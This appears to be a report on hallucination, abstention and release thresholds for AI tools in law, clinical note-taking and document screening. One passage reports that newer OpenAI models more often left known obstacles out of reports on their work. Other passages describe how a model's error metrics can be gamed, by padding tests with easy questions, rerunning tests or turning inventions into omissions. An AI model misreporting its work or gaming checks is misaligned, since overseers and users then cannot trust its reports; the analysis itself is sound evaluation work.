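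These figures do not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. Charlotin generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. The figures therefore omit invented citations that nobody noticed and those that a judge noticed but ignored. Part of the growth may also come from courts checking citations more closely.

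The mix of errors in court records probably differs from the mix in what the tools produce. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis of 3,609 errors by LawDistrict, a company that sells legal documents, which classed 53% as invented cases, 26% as misdescriptions of real cases and 20% as false quotations. A judge's clerk can confirm in minutes that a case does not exist, but may need hours to show that a brief misreads a real one. Error penalties based only on court records would therefore probably give too little weight to misread cases.

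*From Hallucination to Sanctions* (National Law Review, 2026) describes a New York trademark dispute, *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in a brief for the defendant did not exist. When the court demanded an explanation, the lawyer's response contained another false citation, and he then filed a proposed reply brief with another invented case. By his own account, he had put the first brief through three rounds of AI review, but he never checked the citations himself.

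In February 2026, Judge Katherine Polk Failla found that the lawyer had acted in bad faith and entered a default judgment, so his client lost the case without a trial. In October, the court ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. The heaviest sanction fell on the client, who had not written the brief. It was this severe largely because the lawyer had been repeatedly defiant. A lawyer who promptly corrected a single invented citation would be unlikely to face the same result.

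The judge held that even if the lawyer's account were true, he would have broken the rules by submitting cases without reading them, so a low hallucination rate would not have excused him. She did not object to the use of AI for research and writing.

Most penalties are far lighter. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports that the company Lexum found that 77% of 250 Canadian proceedings with misused AI ended in a warning or without a recorded sanction. People without lawyers accounted for 83% of the decisions it examined, and courts may be reluctant to punish them. A firm would therefore set a low error penalty if it used the typical sanction and a very high one if it used *Flycatcher*. An average over many cases would be a better guide, but it should also include the time that opponents and courts lose.

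Courts do not always catch fabrications either. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a Mississippi case in which a federal judge's order cited a nonexistent appellate decision and included invented extracts from a statute. A law clerk had drafted the order with an AI tool. In October 2026, the appeals court vacated the judge's injunction and sent the case to a different judge.

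### Fabrications and omissions in clinical notes

A note-drafting tool summarizes a recorded consultation or a patient's existing records, and a clinician is supposed to check and sign the summary. If the draft lists a penicillin allergy that the patient never mentioned, a later doctor may choose a less suitable antibiotic. Leaving out an allergy that the patient did mention is more dangerous, because a later doctor may prescribe penicillin. With a drug dose, an invented figure may be more dangerous than a blank, because a clinician would ask about the blank but not the figure.

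Asgari and colleagues counted both hallucinations and omissions in the study that produced the 1.47% hallucination rate mentioned earlier. Clinicians checked each sentence of the AI-drafted notes against the consultation transcripts, and each sentence of the transcripts against the notes. They called an error major if it could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
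|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999, in the notes | 49,590, in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (17% of omissions) |

The two error rates are not directly comparable because they have different denominators, but the counts come from the same notes. A hallucination was about 2.6 times as likely as an omission to be major. However, omissions were so much more common that they made up 77% of the major errors, so a release test that counted only hallucinations would have missed most of the errors that could affect a patient.

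The older evaluation of summaries for 100 emergency department visits also found both faults common. Of GPT-4's summaries, 42% contained a hallucination, 47% left out clinically relevant information, and only 33% had no errors. Reviewers rated the potential harm of each error on a scale up to 7. The average was 0.57, but a limit on the average would not catch the three errors that scored 4 or more, the level at which permanent harm was possible.

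There is little evidence on how model-written notes compare with human ones. Asgari and colleagues refined their prompts and workflow, which brought major errors below the rates that earlier studies reported for notes written by people. Those studies covered different consultations, so the comparison is rough. In a fairer test, clinicians and the tool would write notes on the same consultations, and graders would not know who or what had written each note.

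A rule that only prohibits fabrication can make clinical notes worse. In a hypothetical example, a tool drafts notes on 1,000 consultations in which patients mention 20,000 relevant facts in total. Its developer adds a filter that deletes any statement the model is unsure about.

| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts recorded | 19,400 | 18,500 |
| Relevant facts left out | 600 | 1,500 |
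| Invented statements | 100 | 20 |
| Invented statements as a share of all statements | 0.51% | 0.11% |

If the release rule allows at most 0.2% invented statements, the tool fails without the filter and passes with it. The rule ignores omissions, so it would also pass a tool that produced blank pages. The filter removes 80 inventions but also 900 facts, some of which may be allergies, so it improves the notes only if an invention does more than 11 times as much harm as an omission. If all major errors did equal harm and minor ones did none, an invention would do about 2.6 times as much harm as an omission, based on the severity grades in Asgari and colleagues' study, and the filtered notes would be clearly worse.

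Abstention in a clinical note has to be visible, because omissions are harder to spot than false statements. If nobody discussed allergies, the model can write "allergies not discussed". If the recording is unclear, it can flag a possible penicillin allergy for the clinician to confirm. Writing "no known allergies" in either case would be a fabrication, although it would make the note look complete.

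A developer could give a clinical note-taking tool two confidence cut-offs. The tool would state an allergy as fact above the higher one, flag it for confirmation between the two and leave it out below the lower one. The lower cut-off for allergies should be very low, since a needless question takes seconds and a missed allergy can be fatal. There is little reason to flag a remark about a patient's holiday. Too many flags also make each one less useful, because clinicians in a hurry may approve a dozen without reading them.

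A release threshold for clinical notes should limit major omissions as well as major fabrications, so that it doesn't favour only caution in what the tool writes. Graders have to compare the notes with the consultation to measure both.

### Screening documents for relevance

In a lawsuit, each side may have to search its own files and disclose the relevant documents to the other. Researchers writing a systematic review, which gathers all the studies on a question, similarly screen thousands of titles and abstracts for relevance. A model can help by discarding irrelevant items. Its recall is the share of relevant items it keeps.

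A model that keeps an irrelevant document wastes a little of a reviewer's time, but if it discards a relevant one, reviewers may never see it. The lost document could be the email that decides the lawsuit or the trial that found a drug to be harmful. When the model is unsure, it should therefore abstain by keeping the document for a person to read.

The threshold for discarding a document depends on reading time and the harm of losing a relevant document. Suppose reading a document takes 2 minutes and losing a relevant one does harm equivalent to 200 minutes. Discarding a document with a probability *p* of being relevant then does an expected harm of 200*p* minutes. The model should keep the document if this exceeds 2 minutes, which happens when *p* is above 1%, so it should discard a document only if it is at least 99% sure that the document is irrelevant. If reviewers overlook a fifth of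 the relevant documents they read, the cut-off rises only slightly, from 1% to 1.25%.

*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) tests this kind of asymmetric decision on six datasets, using models that return a score for a yes-or-no decision instead of writing text. Two of the datasets involve filtering documents, and the other four involve blocking harmful or malicious inputs. The paper assumes that nobody is available to settle doubtful cases, so the system must take the safer action, which for documents is to keep them. Where reviewers are available, the same rule sends them the doubtful documents.

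The researchers set a budget for the false omission rate, which is the share of discarded documents that were relevant. They compared three ways of choosing the cut-off. The naive method treats the score as the probability that a document is relevant, so a budget of 15% means discarding everything with a score below 0.15. The empirical method picks a cut-off that met the budget on a labelled sample. Learn Then Test also uses a labelled sample, but accepts a cut-off only with strong statistical evidence that the true rate is within the budget. If no cut-off qualifies, the system discards nothing.

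Across all datasets and budgets, the naive method exceeded the budget in 42.0% of the cases where its error rate could be measured, the empirical method in 51.7% and Learn Then Test in 7.8%. The trade-off was that Learn Then Test often found no acceptable cut-off. At a budget of 15%, this happened for 23 of the 47 combinations of model and dataset.

Messoudi and Mansar report the false omission rate and the share of irrelevant documents discarded. Since about half the documents in each filtering test were relevant, readers can calculate recall from these two figures. The table shows the results at a 15% budget for two models, Typesafe AI's Jev and OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna. SciDocs contains scientific papers, and StackOverflow contains programming questions.

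| Dataset and model | Method | Irrelevant documents discarded | False omission rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciDocs, Jev | Naive | 90.9% | 22.8% | 74% |
| SciDocs, Jev | Learn Then Test | 76.8% | 13.7% | 88% |
| SciDocs, GPT-6-Luna | Naive | 99.0% | 31.5% | 56% |
| SciDocs, GPT-6-Luna | Learn Then Test | None | None discarded | 100% |
| StackOverflow, Jev | Naive | 25.1% | 8.1% | 98% |
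| StackOverflow, Jev | Learn Then Test | 44.3% | 16.6% | 91% |
| StackOverflow, GPT-6-Luna | Naive | 40.9% | 10.1% | 95% |
| StackOverflow, GPT-6-Luna | Learn Then Test | 42.5% | 11.3% | 95% |

On SciDocs, GPT-6-Luna with the naive cut-off removed almost all the irrelevant papers but also lost 44% of the relevant ones, because it scored many of them too low. The same method stayed within the budget for both models on StackOverflow, so testing only there would not have revealed the problem. Even with Learn Then Test, Jev slightly exceeded the budget on StackOverflow.

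Jev met the budget on SciDocs but still lost about one relevant paper in eight. A systematic review that missed one trial in eight could reach the wrong conclusion, especially if the missing trials had unusual results.

The problem is much greater when relevant documents are rare, as they often are in litigation. Suppose 1,000 of a company's 100,000 documents are relevant. A filter that discarded all 100,000 would have zero recall, but its false omission rate would be only 1%, well within a 15% budget. To discard 80,000 documents and keep 90% of the relevant ones, the filter could lose at most 100 relevant documents, a false omission rate of about 0.13%. A release threshold for screening therefore needs a minimum recall, and any budget for false omissions should be based on that minimum and the expected number of relevant documents.

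High recall in screening also cannot recover articles that the earlier search missed. In Wu and colleagues' test, a screener that kept every article the models found would have had perfect recall, but the finished review would still have lacked most of the evidence.

The main objection to keeping doubtful documents is the workload. At 2 minutes each, reading 100,000 documents takes more than 3,300 hours, and a small client may settle a good case because it cannot pay for that. This is a reason to find a model that better separates relevant from irrelevant documents. Raising the cut-off on a poor model reduces the reading but also discards evidence, which may harm the other side in the lawsuit.

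Relevant documents that contain confidential legal advice are normally exempt from disclosure. Sending one to the other side can be as harmful as withholding a document they were entitled to see. A reviewer should therefore check any document whose relevance or confidentiality is in doubt, and the firm should hold back any that may be confidential until the reviewer has decided.

### Why one weight fails across the three tasks

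Suppose a vendor set *L* = 3 for all its products, so that a model makes a statement only when its confidence is at least 75%. This rule is plausible for a question of law, though perhaps too lenient for a court filing. In a clinical note, the model would leave out an allergy if it estimated a 70% chance that the patient had mentioned it. In document screening, where the statement is "relevant", it would discard a document with the same estimated chance of being relevant. By the figures above, that would save 2 minutes of reading at an expected loss of 140 minutes.

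Applying the penalty to wrongly discarded documents instead would correct the rule's direction, but the penalty would still be too low, since the right value in that example is 99. The model would discard a document once it was 75% sure that the document was irrelevant. It would therefore discard a document with a 20% chance of being relevant, at an expected loss of 40 minutes.

In all three tasks, the most harmful error is often one that the reviewer has no reason to look for. A citation may lead to a real case that holds the opposite of what it is cited for, a clinical note may read well but omit an allergy, or a relevant document may never reach the reviewer. A doubtful item does less harm if it stays visible to someone who can settle it. The lawyer would see a clear statement that the tool found no ruling, the clinician would see a question in the draft, and the document reviewer would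 have one more document to read.

The weight can also vary within a task. A firm may accept a doubtful answer in notes for an internal meeting and reject the same answer in a brief. A hospital may tolerate a missing detail about a patient's job but not about her allergies. A single weight averaged over such cases will be too strict for some and too lenient for others.

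## Weights, ceilings and vetoes in actual release rules

An organisation that has decided how much each error matters still needs a rule for passing or failing a model. It can combine right and wrong answers in one weighted score, set a separate limit for each kind of error, or reject a model for a single serious fabrication. A model with the same results can pass under one of these rules and fail under another.

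In a hypothetical test of 1,000 legal questions, Model A answers 700 correctly and 300 incorrectly. Model B answers 650 correctly and 50 incorrectly, and declines 300. Thirty of Model A's wrong answers and two of Model B's cite invented court cases.

| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| **Weighted score:** right minus wrong answers, per question asked, of at least 0.35 | 0.40: passes | 0.60: passes |
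| **Ceilings and a floor:** selective error of at most 10%, invented cases on at most 0.5% of questions, accuracy of at least 60% | 30%, 3% and 70%: fails | 7.1%, 0.2% and 65%: passes |
| **Veto:** no invented cases | 30: fails | 2: fails |

The cut-offs are arbitrary, and Model A would also have failed the first rule if the minimum score had been 0.5. But only the weighted score lets good results on some questions make up for an invented case on another.

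### Weighted scores

The first rule deducts one point for an invented case, as it does for any other wrong answer, so one extra right answer cancels it out. If an organisation raises the deduction for invented cases to 20 points, Model A's score falls to −0.17 and Model B's to 0.56. Model A now fails, but a model could still offset each invented case with 20 routine right answers.

A weighted score gives developers a reason to keep improving, because every error they remove raises it. They can also use it to decide which doubtful answers to withhold, but those decisions are only as good as the weights' estimate of the real harm. Suppose a new version of Model B answers 200 of the 300 questions that the old one declined, and gets 120 right and 80 wrong. Its score rises from 0.60 to 0.64, while its wrong answers rise from 50 to 130. If a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a right one does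 good, the new version is worse, even though the rule encouraged the developer to build it.

The simplest way to game a weighted score is to add easy questions. If the test had 2,000 more easy questions and Model A got them all right, its score would double to 0.80, but it would still make 300 errors and invent 30 cases. An organisation can prevent this by fixing the questions and the weights before anyone runs the test.

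### Separate ceilings

Under the second rule, no number of right answers can make up for Model A's invented cases. The new version of Model B would also fail, because its selective error is 14.4%. The accuracy floor is meant to reject a model that declines almost everything.

Ceilings encourage developers to get just below each limit and then stop. Under a 10% ceiling on selective error, cutting the error from 9% to 2% does not change the release decision, while a model at 10.1% fails even if it answers far more questions than its rivals. An organisation with several passing models therefore needs another way to choose between them, and a weighted score would work.

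A developer can also move errors into a category that has no ceiling. The filter for clinical notes described earlier did this by turning inventions into omissions. A legal tool could replace an invented case with "courts have held" and no citation. This would satisfy a limit on invented cases but leave the lawyer with a claim harder to check.

Adding easy questions can also bring a model under a ceiling, because most ceilings are percentages. With the 2,000 extra questions, Model A's selective error would fall to exactly 10%. Its invented cases would still be over their limit, at 1% of questions, but another 3,000 easy questions would bring them down to 0.5%. Separate ceilings for hard and easy questions would prevent this.

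### Vetoes

Correct answers to easy questions do not help a model avoid a veto, because a single invented case triggers it. A veto can apply to each document or to the whole release. Suppose each model's 1,000 answers go into 100 memos of ten answers each, with no more than one invented case per memo. A veto on documents would give no credit for 30 of Model A's memos and 2 of Model B's, while a veto on the release would reject both models.

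When the veto applies to whole documents, a memo with one fabrication loses all credit, so it scores the same as a memo with six. Developers therefore gain most by fixing the memos that are nearly clean, and have little reason to work on the worst.

A veto on the whole release gives developers a reason to test as little as possible. If 0.1% of a model's documents contain a serious fabrication, a test of 100 documents has about a 10% chance of finding one, and a test of 1,000 has about a 63% chance. A developer could also repeat the test and report only a clean run. With three attempts at the 1,000-document test, the chance of at least one clean run is about 75%. The rule therefore has to set the number of documents and require the developer to report every run.

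Any veto also depends on which errors count as serious. A developer that grades its own documents could classify an invented case as minor because the argument did not depend on it, so the grader should be someone with no stake in the result.

### A veto in a test of legal work

Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, its version of a test from the legal AI company Harvey, uses a veto on documents. It has 120 private tasks, five in each of 24 areas of law. In a public example, the model reads the contracts of a company that is up for sale and reports which ones restrict a change of ownership. Harvey gives the model a closed set of documents for each client matter, so graders can compare the finished work with a known file.

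For Harvey's LAB, experts write criteria for what each piece of work must contain. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* describes a task about a fictional $458 million acquisition, with 57 criteria covering nine legal issues. The work passes only if it meets all 57 criteria.

The original version had no separate check for hallucinations. When that version launched, Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, led by passing 14.2% of tasks. Harvey's studies with lawyers then found that hallucinations strongly affected which documents the lawyers preferred, so the two companies added a check against the source documents in v1.1. Scores on the two versions are not comparable because the tasks, criteria and judges also changed.

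Three language models from different companies, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5, grade each piece of work criterion by criterion. A task's score is the share of these models that pass the work on every criterion. But the task scores zero if the work contains a material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. Minor hallucinations, which are errors unlikely to change the legal interpretation, do not affect the score.

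The table shows six models at their highest settings. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and Astra for Law 6.2 are from OpenAI, and the two Muse models are from Meta.

| Model | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
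| GPT-6 Astra | 90.6% | 0.03 | 8.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

Muse Spark 1.3 met the largest share of criteria but came tenth on the leaderboard. GPT-6 Astra met far fewer criteria but had hardly any material hallucinations, and it scored almost the same. Under a simple average of criteria met, Muse Spark would have beaten every OpenAI model.

Artificial Analysis does not list scores without the veto, but the hallucination counts put an upper limit on how much the veto lowered some models' scores. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 0.06 material hallucinations per task, so at most about 6% of its tasks contained one. Without the veto, it would have scored at most about 21%, so most of its lost credit came from unmet criteria.

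The veto's effect could be much larger for Muse Spark. If its hallucinations were scattered at random, about 81% of its tasks would have contained at least one. They may well have clustered in fewer tasks, so its score without the veto is unknown.

### How the legal test treats a doubtful statement

A missed criterion and a material hallucination both reduce a task's score to zero. Suppose one criterion requires a contract's notice period, which is hard to work out from the file. The task fails whether the model omits the period or guesses it wrong, so the model loses nothing by guessing. On required facts, the main score therefore has an answer threshold of zero, as accuracy scoring does.

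The model does not see the criteria, so it has to guess which facts they require. Let *q* be the probability that a criterion requires a doubtful statement, and *p* the probability that the statement is right. If everything else in the document is sound, leaving the statement out keeps the task alive with probability 1 − *q*, and including it does so with probability *p*. The model should include the statement when

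*p* > 1 − *q*.

Under the veto, a 10% chance of being right is enough to justify stating a fact that is 90% likely to be required, but the model should be 90% sure before adding a side remark that is only 10% likely to be required. The veto therefore discourages inventing minor details but not guessing at the main facts, where an error may do the most harm.

A second measure on the same test, the near-pass rate, also counts work that misses one or two criteria, but work with a material hallucination still scores zero. A model can therefore leave out one doubtful fact and still get credit. A law firm that considers an invented fact worse than a missing one would learn more from the near-pass rate than from the main score.

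The highest main score was 20.8%, so a firm that required 50% on this test would release no model. That threshold may be right for work that is sent out without review, but a lawyer might find a draft useful with no material hallucinations and one missed criterion out of 57.

Developers now use the score in their publicity, which gives them a reason to reduce material hallucinations. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra passed at more than twice the rate of Claude Fable 5.2, at about a sixth of the cost. Both figures match the leaderboard. But the claim is about ranking, and a model can rank first without meeting any fixed standard.

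### OpenAI's ranking of answers

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record later updates, including one in August 2026 that changed the guidance on false premises and added a section on being clear about limits.

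The ranking has no point values, but hypothetical ones show how it could work. Suppose the five outcomes earn 1, 0.8, 0, −2 and −3 points. A model should then decline when its chance of being right is below about 71%, give a hedged answer between about 71% and 83%, and answer without a hedge above 83%.

The examples in the Model Spec do not follow the ranking exactly. For a hard mathematics problem, the reply "This question is too hard for me" is a violation, as is a confident wrong solution. A flawed solution has only "minor issues" if the model flags a doubtful assumption, so a hedged wrong answer does better than no answer. OpenAI reverses this order when the user asks for an unusual word's MD5 hash, a long code that is very hard to work out without software. The model complies if it says that it is not sure and recommends a tool, but a hedged wrong hash is a violation. This seems to be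 because an attempt at the mathematics problem could help the user, while a wrong hash is useless.

The Model Spec calls for more caution and clearer statements of uncertainty when an error could cause serious harm. But by default it directs models to express doubt in ordinary words and to give percentages only when asked. A lawyer who reads "I think" cannot tell whether the model's confidence is 60% or 90%, so she cannot apply her own threshold.

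This guidance also has the lowest of five levels of authority, so a company that builds a product on the model can override it. It is a goal rather than a release rule. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls the Model Spec a "north star" and presents tests that measure how closely OpenAI's models follow it.

### Whether hallucination has blocked a launch

The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 shows how good results can outweigh a warning even without a formal score. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the other tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so OpenAI launched it, which the company later called the wrong decision.

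The commitment that followed in May 2025 was closer to a veto. OpenAI listed hallucination among its "blocking concerns", which could stop a launch even when user trials looked good. Because OpenAI gave no numerical threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether a given result should have stopped a launch.

Later results suggest that a rise in hallucination does not automatically block a launch. According to the news site Aigazine, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 (the safety report published with the model) compares three models on prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations.

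| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on both measures, and OpenAI released it about six months after making the commitment. A rule that no model may hallucinate more than the one before would have blocked that release. These figures come from a later comparison, so OpenAI may have had different ones at launch, or it may have used a fixed ceiling that GPT-5.1 met.

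A similar case came with GPT-6.2 in November 2026. According to a passage quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, OpenAI found that the two new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Such omissions could mislead a user about whether a task is finished. OpenAI disclosed the finding and released both models.

OpenAI does use blocking tests for other risks. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new alignment evaluations that test whether a model stays within the limits people set for it. These evaluations could block the company's own staff from using the model. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses the models against set capability levels for biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, but not for hallucination.

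OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published a hallucination rate above which they would not release a model. They may have internal limits, and a model that failed one might never become public. The lack of known cases where hallucination blocked a launch is therefore only weak evidence that it never does.

### Right, wrong and declined answers in system cards

A buyer can apply its own release rule to a developer's results if the developer reports how many answers were right, wrong and declined. Whether all three counts are reported varies between companies and even between tests in the same report.

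Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, gives enough detail to estimate selective error on at least one test. The notes in *Honesty & Hallucinations* quote its results on 100Q-Hard, a set of difficult factual questions. The model got 60.1% right and was unsure on 12.9%. If all the other responses were wrong, the model got 27.0% wrong, a selective error of 31%. It would then pass a 60% accuracy floor but fail a 10% ceiling on selective error. For two other factual tests, the notes give only the share of correct answers, about 70% on both.

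Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro gives a single score of 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of OpenAI's test. That score doesn't show how the other responses divide between errors and abstentions.

By contrast, the hallucination chapter in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card has only one subsection, which covers cases that users had flagged. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), OpenAI's October update, has the same structure. Flagged cases show whether a new model repeats known mistakes, but they leave out errors that users didn't notice. They are also likely to be harder than ordinary questions, so a buyer cannot use them to estimate the error rate in its own work.

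The GPT-5.2 figures come from prompts closer to ordinary use, but they do not show how often the model declined to answer. A model could reduce its incorrect claims and major errors by making fewer claims. A ceiling based on these figures would need a separate test of what the responses left out.

Published figures can also change after a launch. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. On 22 September, it corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, because it had set up the earlier runs incorrectly. A hospital that had used the original scores for a release threshold would have had to recheck its decision.

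### The EU's duty to set a threshold

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems choose their own thresholds but requires them to do so before testing, so they cannot pick limits to fit their results. Article 15 requires them to declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. A hospital or court can then compare the declared figures with its own threshold, but the provider chooses what to measure and could report accuracy without the abstention rate.

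Article 9 also limits how far a provider can rely on a weighted score, because the remaining risk has to be acceptable for each hazard as well as for the system overall. If a note-taking tool invented drug doses too often, a low average error rate would not be enough. This resembles a separate ceiling for each hazard, although the provider still decides where to set each one.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a July 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as many medical devices.

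Many of the tools discussed so far may never come under these duties. The list includes systems that help judges research and interpret the law, but not research tools used by law firms. A firm that wanted a threshold for such a tool would have to put it in the purchase contract.

### US federal purchasing rules

US Executive Order 14319 of July 2025 requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies in memorandum M-26-04 to write the order's principles into their contracts.

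Neither document sets a maximum error rate or a minimum rate of abstention. The wording on uncertainty applies only when the available evidence is incomplete, so it does not cover facts that are well documented but that the model has not learned, such as the date of a minor court ruling. A wrong guess about such a fact would still break the order's requirement to be truthful.

The order directs agencies to include in their contracts, where practicable, a clause making the vendor pay for removing its model if the agency ends the contract because the vendor broke these terms and did not correct the problem. This gives vendors a reason to comply, but a dispute would be hard to settle unless the contract also named a test and a pass mark.

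### Clinical safety standards in England

NHS England published guidance in April 2025 on AI tools that listen to consultations and draft notes. The guidance refers buyers to two existing safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for the supplier and DCB0160 for the organisation that uses the product. Both require a list of hazards, an estimate of how likely and how severe each one is, and a written safety case.

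The supplier has to judge whether the risk from each hazard is acceptable under the criteria in its own safety plan, and the hospital has to do the same for its own use of the tool. An invented allergy and a missing one can therefore be separate hazards with separate limits. But the standards predate current language models and set no maximum rate for either fault, so a supplier and a hospital could both follow them and still choose different limits.

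## Showing that a model meets a threshold

In the hypothetical legal test, Model B cited invented court cases on 2 of 1,000 questions, or 0.2%, which is below the ceiling of 0.5%. But those questions are only a sample of what lawyers might ask, and the model's true rate could be higher. If it were 0.6%, Model B would have about a 6% chance of citing invented cases on two or fewer of 1,000 questions.

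To show that the true rate is below a limit, a test has to be large enough to rule out higher rates. A common standard is 95% confidence, which means a model whose true rate is exactly at the limit would pass at most 5% of the time.

### Sample sizes

Suppose a tester checks 100 answers and finds no fabrications. A model that fabricates 2% of its answers has a 13% chance of the same result (0.98¹⁰⁰), so the test cannot show that the rate is below 1%.

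If the true rate is 1% and the answers are independent, the chance of *n* answers without a fabrication is 0.99ⁿ. This first falls below 5% at 299 answers, so a test needs 299 answers with no fabrication to show that the rate is under 1%. If the tester allows one fabrication, the chance of passing becomes

0.99ⁿ + *n* × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹,

which first falls below 5% at 473 answers. The last two columns of the table show how often a model that really is below 1% would pass.

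| Errors allowed | Answers needed for a 5% limit | Answers needed for a 1% limit | Chance of passing the 1% test, true rate 0.5% | Chance of passing the 1% test, true rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

The smallest test rejects many good models. A model with a true error rate of 0.5% would need a test of roughly 2,000 answers, with up to 12 errors allowed, to have about an 80% chance of passing. If no errors are allowed, the number of answers needed is about three divided by the limit, so a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 answers.

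Abstentions do not count towards these totals when the limit applies to the answers given. A model that abstains on 30% of questions needs about 428 questions to give 299 answers. The number of abstentions varies by chance, so a tester who wants to be fairly sure of reaching 299 should prepare about 450. If the limit applies to all questions asked, 299 questions are enough, but a model can then pass by abstaining more.

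### The Clopper–Pearson bound

The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the highest true rate that a test result does not rule out. Suppose a tester finds one fabrication in 300 answers, an observed rate of 0.33%. If the true rate were 1%, the tester would still find one or no fabrications 20% of the time. That chance falls to 5% at a true rate of about 1.57%, which is the 95% upper bound. Because the bound is above 1%, the test has not shown that the model meets a 1% limit.

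For *k* errors in *n* answers, the bound is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k*, which most statistical software can calculate. Model B got 50 of its 700 answers wrong, a selective error of 7.1% with an upper bound of about 9.0%, so it meets the 10% limit. It invented two cases in 1,000 questions, which gives an upper bound of 0.63%, above the 0.5% ceiling. A test with two invented cases would need about 1,260 questions to show that Model B meets the ceiling.

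A model with a true fabrication rate at the 1% limit has a 5% chance of passing the 299-answer test, but more than 5% of the models that pass may be at the limit. Suppose a company tests 100 models, 80 with a true fabrication rate of 1% and 20 with a rate of 0.1%. On average, about 4 of the 80 and 15 of the 20 would pass, so roughly one in five of the models that passed would not be below the limit.

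### Choosing an answer threshold from labelled data

A developer can use the same bound to choose an answer threshold that keeps selective error under a limit. As in Salem and colleagues' procedure, the developer tries a range of answer thresholds on labelled questions and keeps the most permissive one whose upper bound on selective error is within the limit. The developer has to fix the model, the prompt, the uncertainty score and the list of answer thresholds first, and the labelled questions should resemble the ones users will ask. If no answer threshold qualifies, the developer cannot show with these data that the system meets the limit.

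Trying several cut-offs gives the system several chances to pass by luck, so the developer divides the allowed 5% chance of a lucky pass among them. With five cut-offs, each gets 1%, so the developer uses a 99% upper confidence bound for each. In this invented example, the limit is 10% and the developer has 1,000 labelled questions.

| Answers let through | Errors | Observed selective error | 99% upper bound |
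|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 9 | 3.0% | 6.2% |
| 500 | 25 | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| 700 | 50 | 7.1% | 9.7% |
| 800 | 76 | 9.5% | 12.2% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 30.0% | 33.5% |

A developer using only observed rates would let through 800 answers. The procedure lets through 700, which gives the same results as Model B. The margin matters because thresholds set on small samples often allow more errors than the limit permits. When Yao and colleagues fitted thresholds to observed error rates, the resulting error rates exceeded a 5% limit about half the time.

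Salem and colleagues call this kind of procedure conformal risk control. Its original form limits an average rate and suits measures that can only fall as the cut-off becomes stricter, such as wrong answers per question asked. For each cut-off, the developer counts how many of the *n* labelled questions would get a wrong answer, *W*, and then picks the most permissive cut-off for which (*W* + 1) / (*n* + 1) is within the limit. With 1,000 questions and a 5% limit, *W* can be at most 49. The average rate over many samples of labelled questions is then at most 5%, but one unlucky sample can produce a cut-off that is too permissive. The procedure with an upper bound for each cut-off limits the chance of such a cut-off, as does Learn Then Test, the method used earlier for screening documents.

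### What the guarantee means

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, July 2026) proved the guarantee for a procedure of this kind. With at least the chosen confidence, the procedure either finds no acceptable cut-off or picks one whose true selective error is within the limit. The guarantee holds even if the score is poor or is not a true probability, but a poor score makes the system abstain more or leaves it with no acceptable cut-off.

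The guarantee holds on average across the answers that are not withheld, not for each one, and it sets no minimum for coverage. It also assumes that the labelled questions and future ones are exchangeable, as if they had been shuffled together and split at random. The model, the prompt and the method of generating answers must also stay the same.

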